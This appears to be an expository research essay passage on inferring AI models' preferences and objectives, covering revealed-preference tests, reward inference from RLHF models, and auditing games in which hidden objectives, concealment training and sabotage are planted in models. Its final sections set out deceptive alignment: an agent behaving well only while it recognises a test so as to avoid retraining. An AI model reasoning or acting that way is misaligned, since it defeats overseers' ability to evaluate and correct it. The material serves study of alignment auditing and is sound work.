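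People do much worse on a harder test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyzes an earlier experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the efficiency index averaged 0.870. The paper also cites evidence that the index depends heavily on the test's design, so comparisons between experiments are rough. Still, GPT-3.5's near-perfect score with two goods is little reason to expect the same with three.

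Andrews suggests having a second model search for budget problems that produce violations, and using the shortfall in efficiency as a penalty during training. This might make the trained model a more reliable adviser, but it would also make the test less informative, since the model might then choose consistently only because of the penalty.

### Ranking hundreds of outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to balance any bias towards one letter. Since 500 events make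 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favoring events that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each event varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The model's choice between events x and y then depends on the gap between their means, divided by their combined spread:

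$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model prefers x is Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the event with the higher mean 84 percent of the time. A good fit means one number for each event, plus some noise, is enough to predict most of the choices.

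The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of events, compared with a quarter for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

These results are good evidence that large models have something like a single ranking of events, but a ranking is not necessarily an objective. A program that scored each sentence by how pleasant it sounded would produce no cycles, and a larger model could just be better at predicting what most people find pleasant. The rankings of different models also became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. The researchers could predict a model's utilities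 from its activations, so the model represents the ranking internally, but this doesn't show that it uses the ranking to decide what to do.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a stricter test on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. They took events from the same list and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder. A ladder about free speech might run from a law that allows criticism of the government only in private to one that allows it everywhere. They kept 100 ladders whose order another model had confirmed, and had the tested models compare every rung with the same 30 other events, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are consistent, improving an event should never make the model choose it less often.

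On average, only 59.5 percent of the resulting curves met this condition. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. So a model could prefer the improved version of an event to the original, the original to a rival event, and the rival event to the improved version.

Consistency did not rise steadily with size either. The table shows the percentage of curves without a reversal for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

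| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

A single odd answer out of 20 can make a curve fail under their score, even though a steadily rising curve explained about 93 percent of the variation on average. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always answered "A" would win exactly half of its comparisons on every rung and get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 percent, but its curves were unusually flat, and only 58 percent of them had a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model.

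Both sets of results make sense if models have a rough overall ranking with many local contradictions. Two events picked at random are usually far apart in such a ranking, so cycles are rare, but neighboring rungs are close enough for contradictions to appear. The contradictions also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, 89 percent of curves about life and species had no reversal, compared with 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

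### What changes the answers

GPT-3.5's consistency depended heavily on how the question presented the prices. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with prices in the form "Y points = 1 unit", without changing any budget. In another version, the model had to choose from a list of 11 points on the budget line. The table gives the average efficiency index.

| Setting | Original format | Prices restated | List of 11 options |
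|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount. If GPT-3.5 had been dividing its points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt, restating the prices would have led it to put more points into the more expensive good and buy equal quantities of both. In the settings about risk and waiting, the quantities almost stopped responding to prices, as this rule predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model fell back on even splits, which are common in text about sharing. A model that strictly followed either rule would satisfy GARP, so the violations suggest that GPT-3.5 switched between rules or made mistakes.

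Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings of the question, typing errors and different labels for the options. The utilities also barely changed when the question followed a long record of software work. These changes don't make the events harder to compare, whereas restating a price requires different arithmetic. A correlation across hundreds of very different events can also stay high even if many close choices flip.

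Even large models sometimes give the same letter when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the format doesn't allow it, because averaging over both orders makes the remaining choices much easier to predict. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide some support for this. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with a single token, without reasoning first. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models put more than 95 percent of their probability on one label.

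Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to estimate a ranking, but an agent doing a task usually sees its options once, in one order. If it is nearly indifferent between them, the order may determine which one it chooses.

With the effect of order removed, all 12 models favored any portfolio that had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. Most produced few cycles, though Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked only 86 percent of the relevant triples consistently. Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function:

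$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures the model's risk aversion. The estimates of β ranged from 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility if β is below about 0.0076, so Qwen 3 should usually choose it and Ministral 3 should usually choose the safer one.

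These estimates depend on which options are offered. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under Boltzmann choice with fixed utilities, this should not change the odds between the original two. For Google's Gemma 4, the average score was equivalent to a 15-fold change in those odds. The change was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, at about 1.2-fold. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, but the strength of their preferences changed. This is a problem for any method that infers the size of a reward from how often a system chooses each option.

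#### Assigned roles

The evidence is mixed on whether assigning a model a role changes its choices. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to decide as various people, such as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with a college education, and found no significant change in its consistency or its estimated preferences. But Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

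A role can also replace the preferences themselves. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians by opening the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. An observer who pooled the answers would see one very inconsistent chooser, even if the model had been consistent in each role. This supports Andrews's advice to test one role at a time. For an agent, the most relevant role is the one its instructions will give it when it is used.

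### From answers to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through choices that have consequences. By this standard, nearly all the evidence about language models in these studies concerns stated preferences, since no model received an item it chose or lost any money.

Even a model's statements can conflict with each other. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices between saving different numbers of lives in different countries to calculate an exchange rate of about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny having such a preference when asked directly.

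They also checked whether the fitted utilities predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. A close second choice counted as a miss, so the utilities may have been more accurate than this suggests. However, these were still answers to hypothetical questions.

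Retraining can also change a model's stated preferences without making them better predictors of its other answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer "A" or "B" as a simulated citizens' assembly would. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. In the freer format, the share of answers that matched its highest utility fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. They regard this as mostly preserving the link between utilities and decisions, but the link was already weak. A developer who checked only the forced choices could easily overestimate how much the retraining had changed.

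Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable objective as an agent. An agent with such an objective would probably answer consistently, but so would a model that had learned a common ranking from text and did not use it when acting. As noted earlier, inconsistent answers don't rule out an objective either. The questions may also fail to cover the objective. For example, questions about world events would probably not have revealed that GPT-OSS-20B made detours to collect useless keys in the grid experiments.

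The content of the answers is more useful than their consistency because it suggests objectives to test. For example, a developer could estimate β from single-token choices, then give the same model an investment account and the tools to manage it. The model would have to find the portfolios itself instead of picking from a labeled pair. If its β is 0.003, it should end up with the portfolio that returns 12 percent in the earlier example, and if its β is 0.011, with the one that returns 5 percent. If the model understood the risks but its trades contradicted the prediction, the fitted utility would not be guiding it as an agent. If the predictions held across several tasks, the developer would have some reason to use the single-token choices to predict similar decisions by the same model in the same role.

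## Do the methods recover objectives that are already known?

Inverse methods can often recover something close to the reward used to train a language model, and investigators have found objectives that other researchers planted in a model and trained it to hide. But most of these tests compare the recovered objective with the training objective, which may differ from the one the model learned.

In the basic test, researchers choose a reward, train a system on it, infer a reward from the system's outputs alone, and compare the two rewards. They can check whether both rewards give the same outputs similar scores, or train a second system on the inferred reward and see whether it behaves like the first.

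### Recovering a penalty for toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. They trained the models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on people's ratings, but a toxicity classifier replaced the human raters and gave less toxic text a higher reward.

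To infer the reward, they paired the trained model's outputs with the original model's outputs. For each output o, they took the original model's internal representation h(o), a long list of numbers, and fitted a weight for each number:

$$\hat R(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$$

The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the trained model's output scores higher than the original model's. It uses only the trained model's text, not its activations.

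The reward inferred for the smaller model correctly classified 84 percent of 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, and the reward inferred for the larger model correctly classified 89 percent. Accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, when RLHF had gone badly. Joselowitz and colleagues then trained the original models on the inferred rewards. The table shows how likely each model was to produce toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

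| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. For the larger one, the true reward barely reduced toxicity, so an inferred reward could match it without being very good.

A bigger problem is that the pairs compare the trained model's non-toxic outputs with the original model's toxic ones. Even if RLHF had taught the model to write short sentences instead of to avoid toxicity, selecting outputs this way would still lead to an inferred penalty for toxicity. The inferred rewards also agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the true reward did. That's useful in a toxicity filter, but an exact copy of the true reward would have made the same mistakes as the true reward.

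The fitting process produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model, one after each pass through the data. Several classified text about equally well but gave very different scores, some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. For someone trying to find out what the model pursues, it is the usual problem that different rewards can fit the same outputs.

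### A range of rewards instead of one

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, addressed this by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They again paired outputs from before and after RLHF, and scored each output by a weighted sum of its features, θ · φ(o). The probability that the trained model's output o⁺ beats the original model's output o⁻ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\, \theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

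where α is a fixed number that sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in reward. The method starts with a bell curve centered on zero for every weight in θ, then uses the pairs to shift and narrow the curves. A weight that stays uncertain has a wide curve.

Bou and colleagues tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Besides toxicity, they tried a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define. The table gives the results for the two Llama models they tested on both rewards. The last column is the F1 score for classifying single texts. A perfect classifier scores 1, and false alarms and misses lower the score.

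| Reward | Model size | Pairs ranked correctly | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.75 |
| Toxicity | 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.85 |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.63 |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.65 |

Guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly. Even the true reward would probably misrank some pairs, since the original model sometimes writes the less toxic text of the two. The larger model gave a clearer result for toxicity, but size made almost no difference for helpfulness.

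The width of the distribution is useful in itself. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, uncertainty about the reward picked out the affected outputs fairly well. It scored 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.6 for a toxicity classifier. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data, and concluded that the method reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. But in a linear model, the variance of a text's reward is

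$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 \, \phi_j(o)^2$$

where σⱼ² is the variance of weight j. The researchers had rescaled the features to average zero, so this sum is already a kind of distance from the average text. The near-perfect correlation mostly reflects the formula. It doesn't show that the inferred reward is right for familiar texts.

### Does updating in rounds reduce ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues divided their data into five equal parts and updated the distribution one part at a time. They then trained the original model on the average reward from each round. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing nonsense, and completed one prompt with just "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

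They attribute the improvement to the sequence of updates, which they argue removes ambiguity. Their main evidence is the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which measures the volume of rewards that remain plausible. It was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five.

Exact Bayesian updating can't produce such a difference from the same data. Whether the five parts arrive together or separately, the result is

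$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \ldots, D_5) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, p(D_1 \mid \theta) \cdots p(D_5 \mid \theta)$$

For example, suppose an observer's precision about a weight (one divided by the variance) starts at 1, and each of five parts of the data adds 2. Updating on one part at a time takes the precision to 3, 5, 7, 9 and then 11, and updating once on all five parts also gives 11.

The difference must therefore have another cause. If the single round used only a fifth of the data, the five rounds had more evidence. If it used all the data, the difference came from the approximation or the fitting, since five rounds of 3,000 steps give the algorithm 15,000 steps to narrow the distribution instead of 3,000. A fair comparison would give a single round all the data and 15,000 steps, and train a model on the result.

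The fall of 701 in the log-determinant is also smaller than it looks. The internal representation in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by about 16 percent. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0 percent with one round and 75.2 percent with five, although the five-round reward did better on single texts.

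More seriously, this number can miss the kind of ambiguity that matters, because Bou and colleagues treat the weights as independent to make the calculation manageable. In the corridor, the coin is worth c and the right end is worth e, and the observer can learn only their sum from training. Suppose each starts with a variance of 1, so that the difference c − e has a variance of 2. That variance should stay at 2 however many episodes the observer watches. But the approximation gives each weight the uncertainty it would have if the other were known. With enough data, it might give a variance of 0.01 for each weight, and so 0.02 for the difference. The log-determinant would fall steadily while the observer learned nothing about whether the agent wants the coin or the right end.

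The later rewards did work better in training. Retraining is a stricter check than accuracy on existing text because it pushes a model toward any output that scores well, including strange ones that neither of the original models would have written. This exposes errors in the reward that the paired data did not.

### A reward that fits any two policies

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a contrastive method in *IR³*. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the original, then train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. This network's score for each response is the inferred reward.

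The paper tests the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every case, but the reported results are a little lower. Rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. The inferred and true rewards agreed on 84 to 88 percent of pairs.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. About as often as not (46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be a tie), GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the model trained on the true reward. In a comparison of methods, the new model achieved about 94 percent of the original improvement in true reward. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on the paired responses without building a separate reward, did slightly better, so a developer can reproduce the behavior without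 an explicit account of the objective.

The theory behind the method starts from a standard description of RLHF. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original policy π₀. If training finds the best policy π_E, then for a prompt x and response y,

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the data can't determine it. The rest is the logarithm of the response's probability after training divided by its probability before training.

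Every pair of policies fits this formula, provided the original policy gives each response a nonzero probability. An observer can define the reward as β times the log ratio and set Z(x) to 1, which makes any trained policy optimal for that reward. Suppose a model answers a question with A or B equally often before training, and answers A 80 percent of the time afterwards. With β at 1, the reward is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. The formula would give the same rewards if random damage to the network's weights had produced the same percentages. Finding a reward this way therefore can't refute the claim that the model learned an objective, just as the Boltzmann formula can't refute the claim that a single policy is optimizing.

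The comparison with known rewards could have failed, but the pattern the network found in the differences between the two models resembled the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, the developer has nothing to compare the pattern with.

A developer who controls training could test the formula by repeating RLHF with a different β. In the example, the reward for A is 1.39 higher than for B. Halving β should double the log odds, so that the model answers A 94 percent of the time. If it answered A only 85 percent of the time, at least one of the two policies would not be optimal for that reward. Passing this test would support the claim that training optimized a fixed reward, but it wouldn't show that the model itself searches.

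Another limitation is that comparing a model with its earlier version reveals only what training changed. If the original model already flattered its users and RLHF did not change that habit, the ratio would be 1 for flattering answers and the inferred reward would not reflect the flattery.

Beigi and colleagues broke the inferred reward into features and looked for those that were unusually high in known cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In models that had learned to write long answers, these features corresponded to traits such as repetition, needless caveats and padding. A score based on the features ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 88 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for length alone. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so it is better at explaining a known proxy than at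 discovering a new one.

### Objectives that the model hides

In an auditing game, one group plants an objective in a model and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, and three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where those scores conflict with human preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring unnecessary decimal places and movie recommendations. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited these biases, leaving out five of them. Finally, they trained it not to reveal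 what it was doing. Concealment also served the objective, because one of the invented biases was heavily penalizing answers that admit to flaws in RLHF.

The second stage of training made the model exploit all five omitted biases more often. A model that had only learned a list of habits would not be expected to exploit biases outside the list, so this is better evidence of a general objective of getting high ratings from reward models than high scores on the training biases would be. However, the model was also trained on documents describing the omitted biases, and it may simply have learned to act on anything in those documents.

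Getting the model to admit its objective was much harder. In one technique, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, in case it reveals something there. In another, it completes a passage about an assistant that behaves oddly. In the original game, the first technique revealed relevant information in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. In the replication, they almost never worked after the final stage of training. But the behavior itself was visible in the model's outputs. While denying that it had a hidden agenda, the model told a user that July has 31.0 days. An observer who collected enough of these oddities might guess what they had in common, even if the model never admitted its objective.

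Access to more than the outputs helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the original game with a chat interface, a search tool for the training data, and tools for interpreting activations. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. The data search and interpretability tools were key to finding the objective. In a different game, outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

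#### Fifty-six models to investigate

AuditBench turns the game into a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, taught through either documents describing it or sample conversations showing it, and each was trained by one of two methods not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

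| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated raw-text prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated samples of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Here the best tools used only outputs, and the interpretability tools were less successful. How researchers plant a behavior makes a large difference, which may explain the apparent conflict with the result from the original game. The raw-text method succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, probably because those models tend to continue raw text with something like the documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage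 points. A developer looking for an objective that emerged by itself can't count on finding traces left by planting.

Investigators often had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of its conversations described this, but investigators called it sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that hypotheses are easy to check, but the right one is hard to think of. In the cases that went well, the investigator got the hypothesis from a tool and tested it with ordinary prompting. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the investigator made it write users' messages, the imagined users kept mentioning that they worked there. The investigator then claimed to be from various AI companies and compared the replies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of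 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

Many of the 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, are habits rather than objectives, so identifying one doesn't necessarily reveal what a system is searching for. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an objective by training three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three without flagging either of two harmless models. But the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, so catching them is a minimum standard for an audit.

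### A learner whose task is known

The nearest thing to a learned optimizer with a known objective comes from a much simpler problem. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave small transformers a series of examples (x, y), where y was a linear function of x, and had them predict y for a new x. Each series used a different function, so the network had to work it out from the examples.

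One way to do this is gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the squared error on the examples. Starting from zero, with N examples and step size η, one step leads to the prediction

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, (x_i \cdot x)$$

A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, can compute exactly this kind of sum. It was not known whether training would teach it to do so.

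Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained one-layer network with one step of gradient descent on 10,000 new problems. The two made almost identical predictions, which changed in almost the same way when the input x changed. When the examples were larger than any in training, both were wrong by the same amount. This is a demanding test because many methods could agree on the right answers. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that different algorithms might still agree this closely, so they also inspected the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand.

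Deeper networks did better than the same number of steps of gradient descent. A modified version of gradient descent, which also transforms the inputs at each step, closely matched the networks. For a five-layer network, this match is weaker evidence because the researchers had to tune a separate step size and transformation for each layer, ten numbers in all.

Later papers differ on the algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) finds a version of gradient descent that takes larger steps in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method instead of gradient descent, one that also accounts for the curvature of the error. For classification problems, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a form of gradient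 descent based on measures of similarity.

For linear problems, the rival algorithms all reduce the same squared error, so researchers can agree on the network's objective even if they disagree about which algorithm it uses. But this agreement depends on seeing more than one step. Suppose the examples (x, y) are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the step size is 0.3. One step of gradient descent on the squared error moves the estimated slope from 0 to 1.5. An optimizer whose objective is to make its predictions as large as possible in the direction of the true answers would take the same first step. On the second step, the squared-error optimizer moves to 1.875, close to the correct slope of 2, while the other overshoots to 3.

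von Oswald and colleagues did run their trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. With a smaller step size, its error fell in step with that of gradient descent, as the squared-error objective predicts. To run this test, they had to feed the layer's results back into it, which someone with access only to the finished network's answers couldn't do.

They describe these networks as learned optimizers. The label is more convincing for a deep network that improves its answer layer by layer than for a single layer, which computes one sum without comparing alternatives. Either way, the task is far simpler than anything a developer would worry about.

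### Training reward or internal objective?

Suppose researchers tested an inverse method on the CoinRun agents that were rewarded in training for getting the coin but ignored it and ran to the right end of the level. If the method examined only training levels and returned "coin", the researchers would count it as a success because the answer matched the training reward. A method that returned "right end" would fail the test, even though it better predicted what the agents did next.

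The same mistake is possible in the toxicity experiments. A model that avoids insulting people and a model that avoids a few hundred rude words would write similar continuations for most prompts, and both would score well with the classifier. An inferred reward that agrees with the classifier on most texts could describe either model. Retraining doesn't distinguish them if researchers test the new model on similar prompts. Matching the training reward does show that the method can extract a known signal from text, and a method that failed at this would be hard to trust with an unknown one.

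A better test would use systems that share a training reward but have learned different things. CoinRun already provides them, because agents become much more likely to pursue the coin if its position varies during training. Researchers could train some agents with the coin always at the end and others with it in random places, then give an inverse method unlabeled records of both kinds of agent in a varied set of levels. They would hold out some levels with the coin in new positions and score the method on how well its inferred rewards predicted each agent's route there. A method that inferred a reward for reaching the coin for every agent would fail this test, even though it would have recovered the training reward perfectly.

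## What if the optimizer knows it is being tested?

An optimizer that recognizes a test may do what its developers intend until the test is over, whatever its internal objective is. The methods described so far assume that a system would make the same choices if nobody were watching. This was a safe assumption for the CoinRun agents, which generally ran past the coin as soon as researchers moved it. It is less safe for recent language models, some of which say in their written reasoning that they may be in a test.

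### Why it might play along

Suppose the corridor agent pursues the right end, and its developers plan ten tests with the coin on the left. If it walks right in any of them, they will retrain it to fetch coins. If it passes all ten, they will let it run unchanged for 100 more episodes. Reaching the right end is worth 1 to the agent each time. Walking right in the first test earns it 1 in total, while fetching the coin ten times and then walking right earns it 100. An agent that pursues the coin would also fetch it ten times, so the developers can't use these tests to distinguish the two agents.

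Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and list three conditions for it. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it scores badly, and expect that threat to end eventually. An agent that cared only about the current episode, or very little about later ones, would walk right immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9 per episode, the 100 free episodes are worth about 3.5 at the time of the first test, which is still more than 1. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 0.002, so the agent reveals its objective.

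The agent doesn't have to be sure it is being tested to fetch the coin. If it expects 100 free episodes later, walking to the right in this episode gains 1 and risks 100, so it is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of a test is below 1 percent. If its estimate never fell that low, the agent would keep fetching coins indefinitely, as its developers want.

Passing tests can even make an observer slightly more suspicious of this kind of deception. Suppose the observer gives a 75 percent chance that the agent pursues the coin, 20 percent that it openly pursues the right end, and 5 percent that it pursues the right end but fetches the coin when it is being tested. An agent that openly pursued the right end would fetch the coin by mistake in one test in ten. Five passed tests practically rule out open pursuit of the right end, and the chance of deception rises from 5 to 6.25 percent.

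Revealed-preference methods fail here because the observer has misdescribed the options. The agent is choosing between one trip to the right end and a hundred, but the observer thinks it is choosing between the coin and the right end. More generally, an agent that knows about a revealed-preference test can hide its utility function by choosing with the test in mind.

### A theorem about finite tests

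Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this worry as a theorem. In an evaluation E, the evaluator can observe a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ about the system specifies how it would behave in every possible history. The system's policy may also depend on a signal z, which can be anything the system observes that correlates with being evaluated, such as the wording of a prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls this dependence evaluation awareness, though it doesn't require the system to understand what a test is.

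The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behavior only on H_E.
2. The hypotheses include policies that can depend on z.
3. Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, lead to the same behavior on H_E and to different behavior somewhere outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test that stays within E can tell θ from θ′. The proof writes out the probability of observing a history h made up of inputs o and actions a:

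$$P_\theta(h) = \sum_z w(z) \prod_t q_t \, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{past}, o_t, z)$$

Here w(z) is the probability of signal z in the evaluation, and q_t is the probability that the evaluator presents input o_t at step t, given what came before. Neither depends on the hypothesis, and the two policies π agree on every history in H_E, so each possible set of results has the same probability under both hypotheses. The hypotheses that match the true one in this way form its indistinguishability set. A system that passes the test could fit any hypothesis in the set that contains the well-behaved one.

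To illustrate the theorem, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid with deadly lava and a bridge. In the evaluation, guardrails always surrounded the bridge. In deployment, they were there only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava, while another avoided it when it saw guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the other one 0.008 percent. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the other one 48.4 percent.

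### How much does this add to the limits of finite data?

Much of the theorem does not depend on test awareness. The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the proof would still work if neither policy depended on z. Two agents that ignored every sign of a test, and behaved differently only in a corridor nobody had tried, would also be indistinguishable. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs exist simply because evaluations are finite.

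The theorem also applies to one evaluation at a time. Every finite evaluation fails to separate some pair of hypotheses, but a different evaluation may succeed. In the lava example, the testers could separate the two hypotheses just by removing the guardrails from some of the layouts.

Test awareness removes a guarantee that finite data can normally give. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 situations at random from those the system will face, and it fails in none of them. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in use is below about 0.3 percent, even after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible situations. This reasoning requires the system to behave the same way whether or not a situation is part of a test. If the system can tell the difference, even a million tests without a failure may provide no information about its failure rate in use.

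How much the guarantee weakens depends on how recognizable the test is. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behavior in evaluation can differ from behavior in deployment:

$$V \;\le\; \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

Here V is the largest possible difference between evaluation and deployment in the probability of any action or set of actions. I(Z;R) is the information that the system's observations Z carry about R, which is either evaluation or deployment, with both assumed equally likely. For example, if the best available clue lets a system guess R correctly 55 percent of the time, I(Z;R) is about 0.005 nats, so V is at most 0.10. An action that the system takes in 1 percent of tests could then occur at most 11 percent of the time in deployment. If the clue is right 75 percent of the time, the limit on V is about 0.51.

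The limit is an average, so it doesn't protect against rare clues. Suppose one use in a million includes a clue that no tester could fake, and the system misbehaves only then. The limit holds easily, but the system would misbehave about a thousand times in a billion uses.

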